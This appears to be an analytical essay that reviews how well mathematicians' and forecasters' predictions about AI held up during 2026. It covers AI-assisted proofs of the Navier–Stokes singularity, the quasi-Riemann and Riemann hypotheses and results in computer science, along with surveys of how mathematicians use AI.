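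Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa also had a claim to credit, because Alpöge and Buckmaster were extending their approach, as Tao (2026) points out in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*. The approach starts with a flow and adds a small, very fine ripple in one place. The larger flow amplifies the ripple exponentially until, just before the blowup, the ripple takes over and can amplify an even finer one. The ripples hardly affect the larger flow, which makes the process easier to control. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had needed an outside force that was not completely smooth, but Alpöge and Buckmaster managed with a smooth one for the Euler equations and several others. Kakaes wrote that a long research programme had made OpenAI's result possible too.

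Buckmaster called the events "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", after the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997. In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) quote him and ask whether mathematics is about to be "solved", as people say chess has been. The comparison does not quite fit this result, because Deep Blue found its own moves during the games, whereas mathematicians directed OpenAI's agents, which could also build on years of specialists' work.

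On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result, in which the singularity forms without any outside force. Tao outlined their method in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge and Buckmaster used a computer to build an approximate flow that repeats its own pattern at smaller and smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it. If each copy is half as wide as the last, it moves twice as fast and lasts a quarter as long. Infinitely many copies then fit into a finite time, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … adds up to 4/3. AI did much of the work, but Tao described the strategy as "one of the expected paths".

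### The quasi-Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger. Around a large number *x*, about one number in ln *x* is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding up 1/ln *x* for every whole number *x* from 2 to *n* therefore gives an estimate of the number of primes up to *n*. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains the Riemann Hypothesis as the claim that the error in this estimate never grows much faster than the square root of *n*.

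| Up to | Number of primes | Estimate too high by about | Square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 78,498 | 130 | 1,000 |
| 1 billion | 50,847,534 | 1,700 | 31,600 |
| 1 trillion | 37,607,912,018 | 38,300 | 1,000,000 |

Bernhard Riemann arrived at it in 1859 by studying the zeta function, which begins as the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … and takes complex numbers *s* as inputs. The important inputs are those where the function equals zero and the real part of *s* lies between 0 and 1. Each of these zeros adds a wave to the count of primes, and if its real part is *r*, the wave grows roughly like *n*ʳ. The Riemann hypothesis is that *r* is 1/2 for all of them, so they all lie on one line.

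A "quasi-Riemann hypothesis" is a weaker statement, that no zero has a real part above some fixed limit less than 1. Nobody had proved any such limit before 6 October, when OpenAI released a proof of one along with several hundred other results. According to Aaronson, the zeros lie at most 3/8 from the line, so no real part is greater than 7/8. There are about 10³⁸ primes below 10⁴⁰. Ignoring smaller factors, the Riemann hypothesis limits the error in the estimate of that count to about 10²⁰, and the new result limits it to about 10³⁵. The new limit is far weaker, but still only about a thousandth of the total.

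Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University told Kakaes that most of the consequences of the full hypothesis follow from the weaker one. Jared Duker Lichtman, the specialist whose bound GPT-5.4 Pro had improved in April, called the proof the most significant achievement of AI in mathematics so far, "by quite a margin".

Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that the proof did not need new concepts, although mathematicians had long expected that it would. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas", some of which he and Radziwiłł had pioneered. Human number theorists had therefore supplied much of the material, and they also unpacked the proof afterwards. But there is no report that anyone had suggested combining these ideas in this way.

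The proof probably didn't take a huge amount of computing either. Leech and colleagues estimated that the October results used an average of about three hours each of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, worth very roughly $100 to $1,000, which rules out thousands of agents working on every problem. Three hours is only an average, though, and an exceptional proof like the quasi-Riemann result may have taken much longer. Only 78 of the 372 results that Leech and colleagues counted were counterexamples, which weakens the complaint from earlier in the year that AI succeeded mainly by finding examples rather than proving general statements.

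### The Riemann hypothesis

In August an Anthropic employee asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab at the Riemann hypothesis". It failed, but Anthropic reported that it had made progress on a related question. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6 percent of the zeros lie on the line, and Claude raised this to 67.2 percent. Such a result does not limit how far the other zeros can be from the line. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* said the hypothesis itself was no closer to being solved than a week earlier.

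On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. They had proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which extends the same claim to a large family of functions related to zeta. Mathematicians use some of these functions to count the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, …, where each term is 4 more than the last. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, and a day later independent mathematicians confirmed that it proves the original Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge did not publish a version in ordinary language, because the drafts ran to more than 250,000 pages.

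It is less clear how he and Claude found the claimed proof. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Kakaes contrasted Alpöge's months of repeated, expert-guided work with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. Alpöge is a number theorist who had already directed Claude to the Jacobian counterexample and the six-sphere. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Dupré, 2026), he shared the credit with Claude: "I believe I have, working with Claude, discovered a proof."

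The method is known only in outline. After a very early look, Tao wrote that the proof appears to use the full power of modern work in arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a vast network of links between number theory and the mathematics of symmetry. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Kakaes that it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. So the proof was not a short trick that everyone had overlooked, though it may contain a much shorter argument that people will extract once they understand it.

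The announcement surprised even people who had followed the year's results closely. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had said at a 2024 workshop that an AI able to prove the Riemann hypothesis "is not one I'd want to meet", according to Scientific American's *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve*. Two years later he compiled Alpöge's code himself and called the result "an historic moment". Professional forecasters had estimated a 10 percent chance that AI or anyone else would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026.

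On the same day, Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the generalized hypothesis, which Masullo had written without AI. Within about eight hours, several readers had used AI models to find problems in it. If someone can repair the draft, people will also have their own proof, but Alpöge and Claude had a checked one first.

### Two results in computer science

Two more results that autumn overturned what many experts believed. The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of choosing "true" or "false" for *n* variables so that they satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three of them. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ attempts, and the hypothesis was that any method's running time must also grow exponentially with *n*. OpenAI's AI refuted this in October, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow wrote in *The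 Exponential Time Refutation*. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, and reported that a Claude model had found the core algorithm without human input. The other result concerns multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices, or tables of numbers, which takes about *n*³ steps by the usual method. Decades of work had reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the true value to be 2. OpenAI's AI proved in November that it is exactly 9/4, according to Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. Ignoring constant factors, multiplying two tables with 10,000 rows each then takes a billion steps instead of a trillion. The biggest question in this area, P versus NP, is still open.

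### Did AI learn to plan, or did people plan for it?

These results would count against Tao's explanation only if the models had planned the long routes themselves. For Navier–Stokes, humans seem to have done much of the planning. Specialists had developed promising strategies over many years, mathematicians directed OpenAI's agents, and the November proof followed a route that experts expected to work. The agents also worked for a combined century, which suggests that the number of attempts mattered. Thousands of agents can try many variations of an approach and drop the failures, which requires much less foresight than choosing a good route at the start.

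The amount of searching explains the quasi-Riemann proof less well, at least if the proof cost anywhere near the average. Nobody is known to have given the model a strategy, and it combined existing techniques in a way that surprised their inventors. That looks much more like working out an approach than like brute force. A sceptic could reply that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, so the model searched a great deal overall even if it searched little on each one, and a few of the problems might have had a hidden short cut. Outsiders can't easily decide between these explanations because, as Leech and colleagues noted, OpenAI released its prompts and a compressed summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the results.

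The Riemann proof can hardly be a single jump, because a 250,000-page argument has to pass through many intermediate results, each in a form that later steps can use. No person could have managed all of them in a few months, so Claude must have organized long stretches of the work. Alpöge may still have chosen the main stages, abandoned dead ends and decided which theories to try. Claude's failure in August doesn't show that Alpöge's guidance was decisive, because the later attempt lasted for months and Anthropic may have had a better model by then.

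By November, AI could sustain much longer arguments than the robots in Tao's analogy could. The quasi-Riemann proof and Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm are the best evidence that it also found the strategy. People did a large share of the planning for Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis, but their part is poorly documented. In all these cases, a person or a company chose the problem.

### What has become of the two judgements

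Tao's "nowhere near" was probably an accurate description of the models' achievements in early 2026, but it was a bad guide to how long the gap would last. Even in August, OpenAI's Noam Brown said that the company had tried and failed to solve other major problems besides the ten it had just solved, and "Sadly no Millennium Prize problems (yet)". *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* also quotes him as saying that OpenAI had not spent much on each problem and could push the computing much further. Five weeks later, OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes result.

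Tao had given other hints of what he expected. In a March interview he said that mathematicians prized the Riemann hypothesis partly because they were pretty sure it needed either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two separate areas. The quasi-Riemann proof fits the second possibility quite well, but nobody yet understands the proof of the full hypothesis well enough to tell which it fits. Later in the year, Williams reports, Tao speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, a casual forecast that was wrong by 24 years.

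Tao foresaw the Navier–Stokes result much better, though only at the last moment. On 3 September he wrote on Mastodon that a mainly AI-generated solution was "increasingly realistic" (Tao, 2026). By then he was less concerned with whether AI could solve the problem than with what mathematicians would lose if it did so in the wrong way. A solution has little direct use in engineering, where people already simulate fluids well, and much of the problem's value lay in the ideas people would develop while working on it. He feared that an AI solution might spoil the problem as a source of further advances. In October, Tao proposed a project in *An experimental AI-math challenge* (2026) that would use AI to deepen people's understanding of mathematics rather than replace it.

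Pak does not appear to have commented publicly on his forecast since April. As worded, it has not been refuted, because he did not claim that every great problem was beyond AI, and π + e is still open. The broader reading, that the most famous problems in general were beyond AI, has been refuted. Saying now that these problems were never the truly hard ones would be too convenient. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) complained in September of a "neverending shell game" in which people dismiss whatever AI has just done and name something else as the real test. He recalled that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that the time to panic was when AI solved a Millennium problem.

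The specific prediction about π + e was at least made in advance, and there is a fair argument for it. A problem's fame does not measure how hard it is for AI. Number theorists had developed an enormous amount of theory around the Riemann hypothesis, and AI turned out to be very good at combining existing theory. Few tools seem to apply to π + e, where most of the relevant proofs still follow a model from 1873. If the problem needs a really new idea, the autumn's results are weak evidence that AI will find one. Brown himself said in August, in remarks quoted by The Algorithmic Bridge, that OpenAI's model "isn't building new branches of mathematics". But the quasi-Riemann hypothesis did not need new concepts either, although experts had expected it to.

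Eight months is too short to test a forecast about centuries. The lack of visible progress so far means little, because AI companies rarely publish their failures and outsiders don't know how hard they have tried. An AI proof that π + e is irrational would immediately refute Pak. So would a smaller advance, such as a proof of a new case of Schanuel's conjecture that covered π and e, because he doubted that AI could make any dent at all.

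## When did mathematicians expect AI to surpass them?

Pak thought that AI would be unable to solve certain problems for centuries, but Daniel Litt told Quanta Magazine that "surely in 20 years" AI tools would be generating mathematics that is better "in many measurable ways" than the work of every human mathematician. He said he would be shocked if this did not happen, and he saw no sign of a slowdown. By December 2026, AI was ahead on some measures, and Litt had conceded a bet due to run until 2030.

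### What the forecast leaves open

Litt did not say which measures he meant. The simplest is the number of open problems solved. OpenAI's October release covered 372, while Litt told Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's progress, that mathematicians typically write one or two papers a year. Another is whether the results would get into the best journals, and Gowers thought the unit distance proof would. New theory is much harder to measure. Litt suggested waiting five years and counting later results that use a proof's ideas, which nobody can do yet for the proofs of 2026.

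AI could be better in "many measurable ways" and still be worse in others, such as choosing questions. It could also produce more than any one person without being able to replace all mathematicians. Litt doubted that any other mathematician could prove the theorems he was proving, because people specialize so narrowly. The forecast also doesn't specify how much help the AI may have.

The 20-year figure is best read as an outer limit. In the Epoch AI interview, which The Algorithmic Bridge dates to January 2026, Litt said his trend line came mainly from "vibes". He joked that in AI forecasts, five years means soon and any longer period means "anything from five years to never".

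### The bet with Besiroglu

On 9 March 2025, Litt made fun of exaggerated predictions about AI in a thread on X. He wrote that when you wanted to smell a flower, AI would smell it for you. The AI researcher and entrepreneur Tamay Besiroglu proposed a bet. According to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, Besiroglu staked $250 that by 2030 AI could write a paper good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals. Litt agreed to pay $750 if he lost.

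Besiroglu (2025), in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*, set out the terms:

- The papers had to be in number theory and as good as those in the *Annals* in 2025.
- The AI had to do new research by itself, without detailed mathematical guidance.
- It could use up to $100,000 of computing per paper, a rough estimate of what such a paper costs when a top mathematician writes it.
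- It had to be able to do this repeatedly, although one exceptional result, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, would also count.
- Litt would be the judge, and he intended to favour Besiroglu if the outcome was unclear.

The odds show roughly what Litt believed. He would win $250 if AI failed and lose $750 if it succeeded. If *p* is the probability that AI succeeds, his average gain is

250 × (1 − *p*) − 750 × *p* = 250 − 1,000*p* dollars

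This is zero when *p* is 1/4. Someone who thought the chance was 10 percent would expect to gain $150, and someone who thought it was 40 percent would expect to lose $150. In general, odds of *n* to 1 against an event break even at a probability of 1/(*n* + 1). So 25 percent was the highest probability at which the bet made sense for Litt, though he later used the figure as his own estimate.

In January 2026 he told Epoch AI that 25 percent now felt "a little bit low". He had also come to think that the bet was a poor test of whether AI would be better than people at mathematical research in general. He pointed out that some mathematicians produced an *Annals* paper every year, while he had produced one so far, but he could still do some mathematics that they could not.

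First Proof changed Litt's mind further. He had expected public models to give two or three clearly correct answers, and they gave two. But with the companies' internal systems included, up to eight of the ten problems appeared to have been solved, and he told Howlett that the performance was higher than he had expected. On 20 February he published the essay *Mathematics in the Library of Babel*, which imagined a library of proofs written by superintelligent AIs. In it he wrote that he now expected to lose the bet, which still had four years to run.

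Litt conceded the bet in early August, less than 18 months after making it. OpenAI had just announced its solutions to ten open problems. The *Annals* had not accepted any AI-written paper, and Litt told Be Giant that AI had not yet met the terms but would do so very soon. The unit distance result in May had not been enough, because Litt had ruled out counting a single odd counterexample to a major conjecture. He wanted evidence that AI could do such work regularly.

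Cost was no longer much of an obstacle. Willison (2026) reports that OpenAI claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each of the ten solutions, but did not disclose how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving them. At $2,000 per attempt, AI could fail 49 times out of 50 and still cost no more than $100,000 per paper. At a 9 percent success rate, roughly that of the October release, each solution would cost about $22,000, including the failures.

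The quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which OpenAI's model proved in October, fits the terms better than anything Litt had seen in August. It is a major result in number theory, and nobody is known to have given the model a strategy. The proof of the full Riemann hypothesis is less clear, even though the terms name it, because Alpöge guided Claude for months.

### What Litt got wrong

Litt gave Be Giant two reasons for his mistake. He had expected AI to do mathematics in a more human way, so that a system able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them, but the models' best work covered "a fairly small sliver of what mathematicians do". He had also thought that the models lacked abilities they would need. Some of these proved easier to acquire than he expected, and others were unnecessary because the models were so far ahead of people in areas such as knowledge that they could compensate.

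His forecasts for the Millennium problems missed by much more. In January he predicted that in the next ten years AI would solve none by itself, and that people and AI together would solve at most one. AI helped solve two within the year. The second prediction was therefore wrong, though the first arguably still holds as worded, because mathematicians directed the work on both problems.

Litt also gave the Riemann hypothesis a 15 percent chance of being proved by anyone within ten years. If the chance was the same each year, it was about 1.6 percent for the first year, and the proof came after ten months. One unlikely event doesn't show that the estimate was wrong, but Litt had based it mainly on human progress on the problem and said that AI's progress had not changed it much.

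### Tsimerman's two years

Jacob Tsimerman, the Toronto mathematician who had once tried to disprove the unit distance conjecture, predicts in Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026) that AI "will be better than mathematicians at doing math within two years". He won a Fields Medal in July 2026. According to Plus, he ended his medal lecture at that month's International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia by suggesting that AI would become superhuman at mathematics in the next few years.

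Reports of the forecast differ in scope. In Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, Tsimerman limits it to "what professional mathematicians currently do". Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, describes the lecture as predicting that AI would propose new conjectures and insightful definitions as well as proofs. Klainerman's version is a much harder test than solving problems, and also harder than Litt's test, because AI could lead on many measures without ever inventing a useful definition.

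Tsimerman announced at the congress that he was temporarily leaving mathematics to work for Google DeepMind, a company that benefits from high expectations of AI. But few other forecasters have changed their working lives so much because of their predictions. He had also stopped taking graduate students, because he feared he would be preparing them for a career that might not exist.

Tsimerman's idea of mathematics may also lead him to expect an earlier date. He told Quanta Magazine that when you are "zoomed in, you just want to win", and he most loves being the first to solve a hard problem. Litt told Epoch AI that his job was to understand things, and that proving a theorem was a way to test his understanding. If AI solved every problem first, Tsimerman could no longer do what he loves most, but Litt could still do much of what he regards as his work.

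### Other forecasts with dates

In a 2023 essay for Microsoft, Terence Tao predicted that the AI of 2026, if people used it properly, would be a trustworthy coauthor in mathematical research. He was right about the year but underestimated how capable AI would be, since by May 2026 a model could produce a complete proof of a famous result. It was also less trustworthy than he predicted, as ChatGPT made up a citation in First Proof's June round.

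Thang Luong of Google DeepMind told Castelvecchi in May 2026 that he hoped AI and mathematicians could jointly win a Fields Medal by 2030. The medals go to mathematicians under 40 every four years, so the 2030 awards are the only chance. Sharing a medal with an AI would require changing the rules, or at least reading them generously. In the same article, Javier Gómez-Serrano declined to guess what the next five years would bring.

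In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median answer was that AI would not solve an open problem like the Millennium Prize Problems until about 2054. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, cites the survey in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027 at 7 percent.

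| Who | When | Forecast | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tao | 2023 | The AI of 2026 will be a trustworthy coauthor | Able enough, but still needs checking |
| AI researchers (median) | December 2024 | A problem of the Millennium kind solved by about 2054 | Happened in September 2026 |
| Litt | March 2025 | At most a 25 percent chance of *Annals*-level papers by 2030 | Conceded in August 2026 |
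| Todd | August 2025 | 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 94 percent by September |
| Litt | January 2026 | No Millennium problem solved by AI alone within ten years | Two solved with AI, both under people's direction |
| Litt | April 2026 | Better than every mathematician in many measurable ways within 20 years | True on some measures |
| Luong | May 2026 | Hope of a shared Fields Medal by 2030 | Open until the 2030 awards |
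| Tsimerman | July 2026 | Better than mathematicians within two years | Open until July 2028 |

Nearly all the forecasts that have come due, or come true early, were too slow, and the longest-range one was off by the most. Tsimerman's forecast could still prove too fast. According to Todd, company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

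### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of extremely hard problems whose answers a computer can check. In August 2025, Todd was more optimistic about AI's progress on it than most of the other members of his forecasting panel. He predicted that AI would score 32 percent by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. The best models had already reached about 40 percent by the end of 2025.

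Other forecasters had done much better over a shorter period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares survey forecasts with the results for the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath, made about a year ahead, was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7 percent. Todd's panel mostly gave lower figures for a date 12 months later.

Todd thinks he was wrong partly because he had not fully appreciated that going from 2 to 4 percent can be as large a step as going from 10 to 20 percent. One way to allow for this is to track the ratio of solved to unsolved problems. A score of 2 percent gives a ratio of about 0.02, 40.7 percent gives 0.69 and 94 percent gives 15.7. If the score was 2 percent at the start of 2025, the ratio grew about 34-fold during the year, to 0.69. At the same pace, it would have reached 9.6 after another nine months, a score of about 91 percent.

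This calculation depends heavily on its starting point. OpenAI's o3 model had raised the score from 2 percent to 24 percent around the end of 2024. Measured from 24 percent, the ratio only about doubled during 2025, and the same method predicts a score of about 55 percent for September 2026. Todd faced a similar choice, because AI had begun to improve faster in 2024 and he couldn't tell whether that would last. He often put his forecasts about halfway between the slower and faster trends, but the faster one continued.

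A high score on FrontierMath does not show that a model can do research. Litt told Epoch AI that such benchmarks mainly measure knowledge. A person who lacks a needed fact has to realize that it might be true and then prove it, which takes reasoning, while a model trained on the literature may be able to recall it. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI added some evidence from Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. FrontierMath problems are rated for the background knowledge, work and creativity they require. The model did worse on problems that needed more background or work, but its scores did not correlate with the creativity rating.

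Litt therefore thought in January that models could do very well on FrontierMath and still be poor researchers. Todd, too, had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. But OpenAI's model solved the unit distance problem less than five months after the best FrontierMath score was 40 percent. Litt may have been right about what the benchmark measured and still have drawn the wrong conclusion, since models could evidently get a long way in research with the abilities it tested.

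### Why experts were too slow

People in the field often call AI's abilities jagged, meaning that a model can be very good at one task and very bad at another that people find easier. This makes it hard for experts to judge a model by its weaknesses. In January Litt pointed out that a model could not "make friends" with a new mathematical object by playing with it for months, as a person would. He had also hardly ever gotten a sensible idea from a model about a deep open problem. A person with these weaknesses would not prove important theorems, but models proved some in the following months.

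Experts also tended to expect the faults of the models they knew to last. In July 2026, Kevin Buzzard told Fortune (2026) that long, delicate proofs were still beyond AI because language models fill gaps with plausible-sounding text and, unlike a colleague, have no reputation to lose. That was a fair description of the models he knew, but Claude's six-sphere manuscript followed only a month later.

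Public caution probably also played a part. After the Olympiad in July 2025, Litt asked in a statement that Willison reproduced whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon, and answered "Obviously not". He was responding to people who exaggerated the result, and he still thinks that many claims about AI in early 2025 were "dramatically overhyped at the time". But someone who read only his posts would have thought him more sceptical than his odds implied. Academics also risk more embarrassment by endorsing a breakthrough that never comes than by recognizing a real one a year late. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted the progress in mathematics, and according to Todd, the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

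This explanation does not work for professional forecasters, who have a strong incentive to be accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews a tournament that began in 2022. Participants underestimated how well language models would do on several benchmarks, including one of competition mathematics. Superforecasters, who have an outstanding record of predicting world events, underestimated it most. They may have relied too much on the rule of thumb that things change slowly. That rule worked well elsewhere. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now.

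Even after the autumn's results, some forecasters thought a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was years away. Zvi (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who said that a week before the announcement forecasters still expected a proof in 2035. At a dinner the evening before the announcement, somebody asked Aaronson whether an AI proof was still several years away. He replied that nobody should be sure of such things any more, citing the quasi-Riemann result.

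### Benchmarks and proofs are not all of mathematics

Sergiu Klainerman, a mathematician at Princeton who works on black holes, accepts that many of the October proofs are correct but denies that they support Tsimerman's forecast. Klainerman argues that famous problems are an especially favourable test for AI, because people have already stated the question and developed the concepts and a large stock of methods. The test leaves out the invention of new concepts and new fields.

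One of his examples is the general fifth-degree equation. Niels Henrik Abel proved that no formula using only arithmetic and roots can solve it. Évariste Galois then studied the symmetries of equations' solutions to explain which equations such formulas can solve. His theory transformed algebra, while Abel's proof has been largely forgotten by mathematicians. If we only counted solved problems, we would credit Abel with settling the question and miss most of what Galois added.

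Klainerman also doubts that AI can learn this kind of creativity from its training data. Papers contain finished ideas and leave out the thinking that led to them. Litt told Epoch AI something similar, but he was less sure that it would hold AI back. He said the seemingly mystical side of mathematical insight might be little more than a way of compressing the many ideas a person has absorbed. The proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis also needed no new concepts, though experts had expected it to.

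Klainerman calls Tsimerman's predictions irresponsible, partly because they demoralize young mathematicians. That effect is a reason to announce a forecast carefully, but it doesn't affect whether the forecast is true. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao avoids the dispute by assuming that AI will be able to do research-level mathematics and asking what mathematicians want from their research.

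But Klainerman and Tsimerman disagree partly about facts, and later results could settle some of that disagreement. Klainerman considers the flows in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof highly unphysical and probably unstable. He thinks it is more important to know whether fluids stay smooth forever from all starting conditions outside some exceptional set, and that answering this is far beyond both people and AI at present. If AI answered it with a theory that other mathematicians went on to use, this would support Tsimerman's forecast more than another hundred solved problems would.

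## Has AI changed how mathematicians work?

Several forecasts in the April feature were about mathematicians' everyday work rather than famous problems. Terence Tao expected that mathematics would soon "look and feel altogether different". He told Quanta Magazine that mathematicians had always studied one problem at a time, but with AI "you can solve thousands of problems at once and start doing statistical studies". At an earlier panel discussion, Quanta Magazine reported, Tao predicted projects with hundreds of people, in which computers might check the results instead of referees. By June 2026 he was calling such work "big mathematics". In the description that Willison quotes from IEEE Spectrum, people do the creative parts of a large project and AI does most of the technical work.

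Others described smaller changes they had already noticed. Javier Gómez-Serrano spent about two-thirds of his working time with AI, Geordie Williamson could run a two-week experiment in 20 minutes, and Ravi Vakil expected to get to things he had never had time for. Johannes Schmitt said that language models had become "good conversation partners" during 2025, even though much of their output was wrong. Some of his colleagues gave up on the models for that reason, but Schmitt ignored the bad ideas and kept the good ones.

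### How many mathematicians use AI, and for what

Hendrik De Bie of Ghent University looked at all 152 papers posted on arXiv in classical analysis and representation theory during one week in mid-September. In *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (2026), he sorted them by what their authors disclosed.

| Authors' statement about AI | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Used it for the mathematics | 53 | 34.9% |
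| Used it only for language, typesetting or figures | 8 | 5.3% |
| Did not use it | 6 | 3.9% |
| No statement | 85 | 55.9% |

The true share is 35 percent if none of the silent authors used AI for the mathematics, and 91 percent if all of them did. Jin and colleagues' figure for August was 14 percent, but it covered all of mathematics. Both figures are shares of papers rather than of mathematicians, and they count a paper with one AI-written lemma the same as a paper whose main proof came from a model. The range should narrow soon, because Springer has told the editors of De Bie's journal that it will require a statement with all new submissions by the end of the year.

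Mathematicians seem to use AI most often to search the literature. Igor Pak, the sceptic about π + e, called ChatGPT "fantastic in finding the right references" in April. Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student at Brandeis, told Understanding AI that he used to face a 500-page textbook without knowing whether it would help, but AI now points him to the results he needs. Jeremy Avigad said many colleagues used AI this way and felt less threatened by a powerful search engine than by a system that proves theorems.

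Some researchers hand much more of their work to AI. *How AI is Changing the Nature of Mathematical Research* (Kearns and Roth, May 2026) reported that AI could write a rigorous proof from a high-level sketch. In parts of theoretical computer science, researchers now habitually try AI first. When someone mentions an open problem, the cryptographer Prabhanjan Ananth told Scientific American, "the first thing is to see if GPT solves it". Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London spent a day using GPT-5.5 Pro for routine work that would once have taken weeks, and compared himself to a conductor who no longer has to play every instrument. He thought most mathematicians did not realize this was possible, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*.

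These accounts seem to clash with the estimate by Pixton that AI speeds up his research by no more than about 15 percent, but both can be right. Suppose a fraction *f* of someone's time goes on tasks that AI makes *s* times faster. Their work as a whole then gets faster by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*)

Two weeks are about 4,800 working minutes, so Williamson's experiments became about 240 times faster. If such experiments take up 13 percent of a person's time, the overall gain is only 15 percent, and making them instantaneous would hardly increase it. If they take up half, the person works almost twice as fast. Pixton expects how useful AI is to vary greatly between people, since they work in different ways on different kinds of problems.

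### OpenAI's October release

OpenAI's October release was the first serious test of the forecast about thousands of problems. It contained 722 manuscripts on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI had posed. OpenAI said that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). It said the quasi-Riemann hypothesis result had not come from this standard procedure, which Leech and colleagues took to mean that the result needed far more computing than the average of three hours.

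OpenAI claimed complete solutions to 63 percent of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27 percent. The results covered most broad areas of mathematics and included 90 of the 500 open problems that AI models had ranked as most important. One of these, a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, asks whether an algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, if it has a solution in fractions. The answer is easy for *y*² = *x*³ − 2, because *x* = 3 and *y* = 5 work. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for whole-number solutions, and OpenAI's model extended that result to fractions.

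That proof is 62 pages long and relies on two other new results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed by 10 October. These dependencies raise the risk of error. If each of the three papers independently had a 95 percent chance of being right, the chance that all three were right would be about 86 percent.

OpenAI supplied a complete proof in Lean for 42 percent of the problems, and about half of the manuscripts had no verification when they came out. Within days OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues considered normal for research at this level. Liu (2026) reports in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that OSVerify, a checking system Liu helped build, later found more mistakes, in 11 of the preprints. A mistake doesn't necessarily invalidate a theorem, and the count of 11 faulty papers is not an error rate. It is harder to say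 how much of the mathematics was new. OpenAI presented all the problems as open, but many manuscripts had incomplete citations, so readers couldn't easily tell which ideas came from earlier work.

### The statistical study that Tao imagined

A release of this size could be useful for statistical analysis, since one model had tried thousands of problems from many fields under similar conditions. Suppose AI can solve 6 percent of the problems in one field and 12 percent in another. With ten problems from each, researchers would expect about one solution in either field and learn nothing about the difference. With 400 from each, they would expect 24 and 48 solutions, a gap that would rarely arise by chance.

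Nobody appears to have published such a study. It would need the field and difficulty of the roughly 3,600 problems the model failed to solve, and OpenAI gave only statistics on the number of attempts. The closest is the tally by Leech and colleagues, who also noticed that the success rate of about 9 percent was far below the 45 percent in an earlier OpenAI announcement. A few smaller studies cover a whole batch of problems. Liu mentions one in which Google's Aletheia tried 700 Erdős problems and solved four open ones by itself.

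All of these measure what AI can do. Tao's remark suggests the more interesting goal of learning about mathematics itself, such as which methods tend to work on which kinds of problems. To do that, researchers would need to see what the model tried on each problem and where it got stuck, but OpenAI summarized this for only ten results.

### Who can work this way

If each of the 4,000 attempts cost the $100 to $1,000 that Leech and colleagues estimated for an average result, the whole run cost between $400,000 and $4 million. Many mathematicians could afford to try one problem this way, but hardly any could afford to try 4,000. Even fewer could afford the 10,000 agents that OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes equations. In both cases, OpenAI also used a model that nobody outside the company could run.

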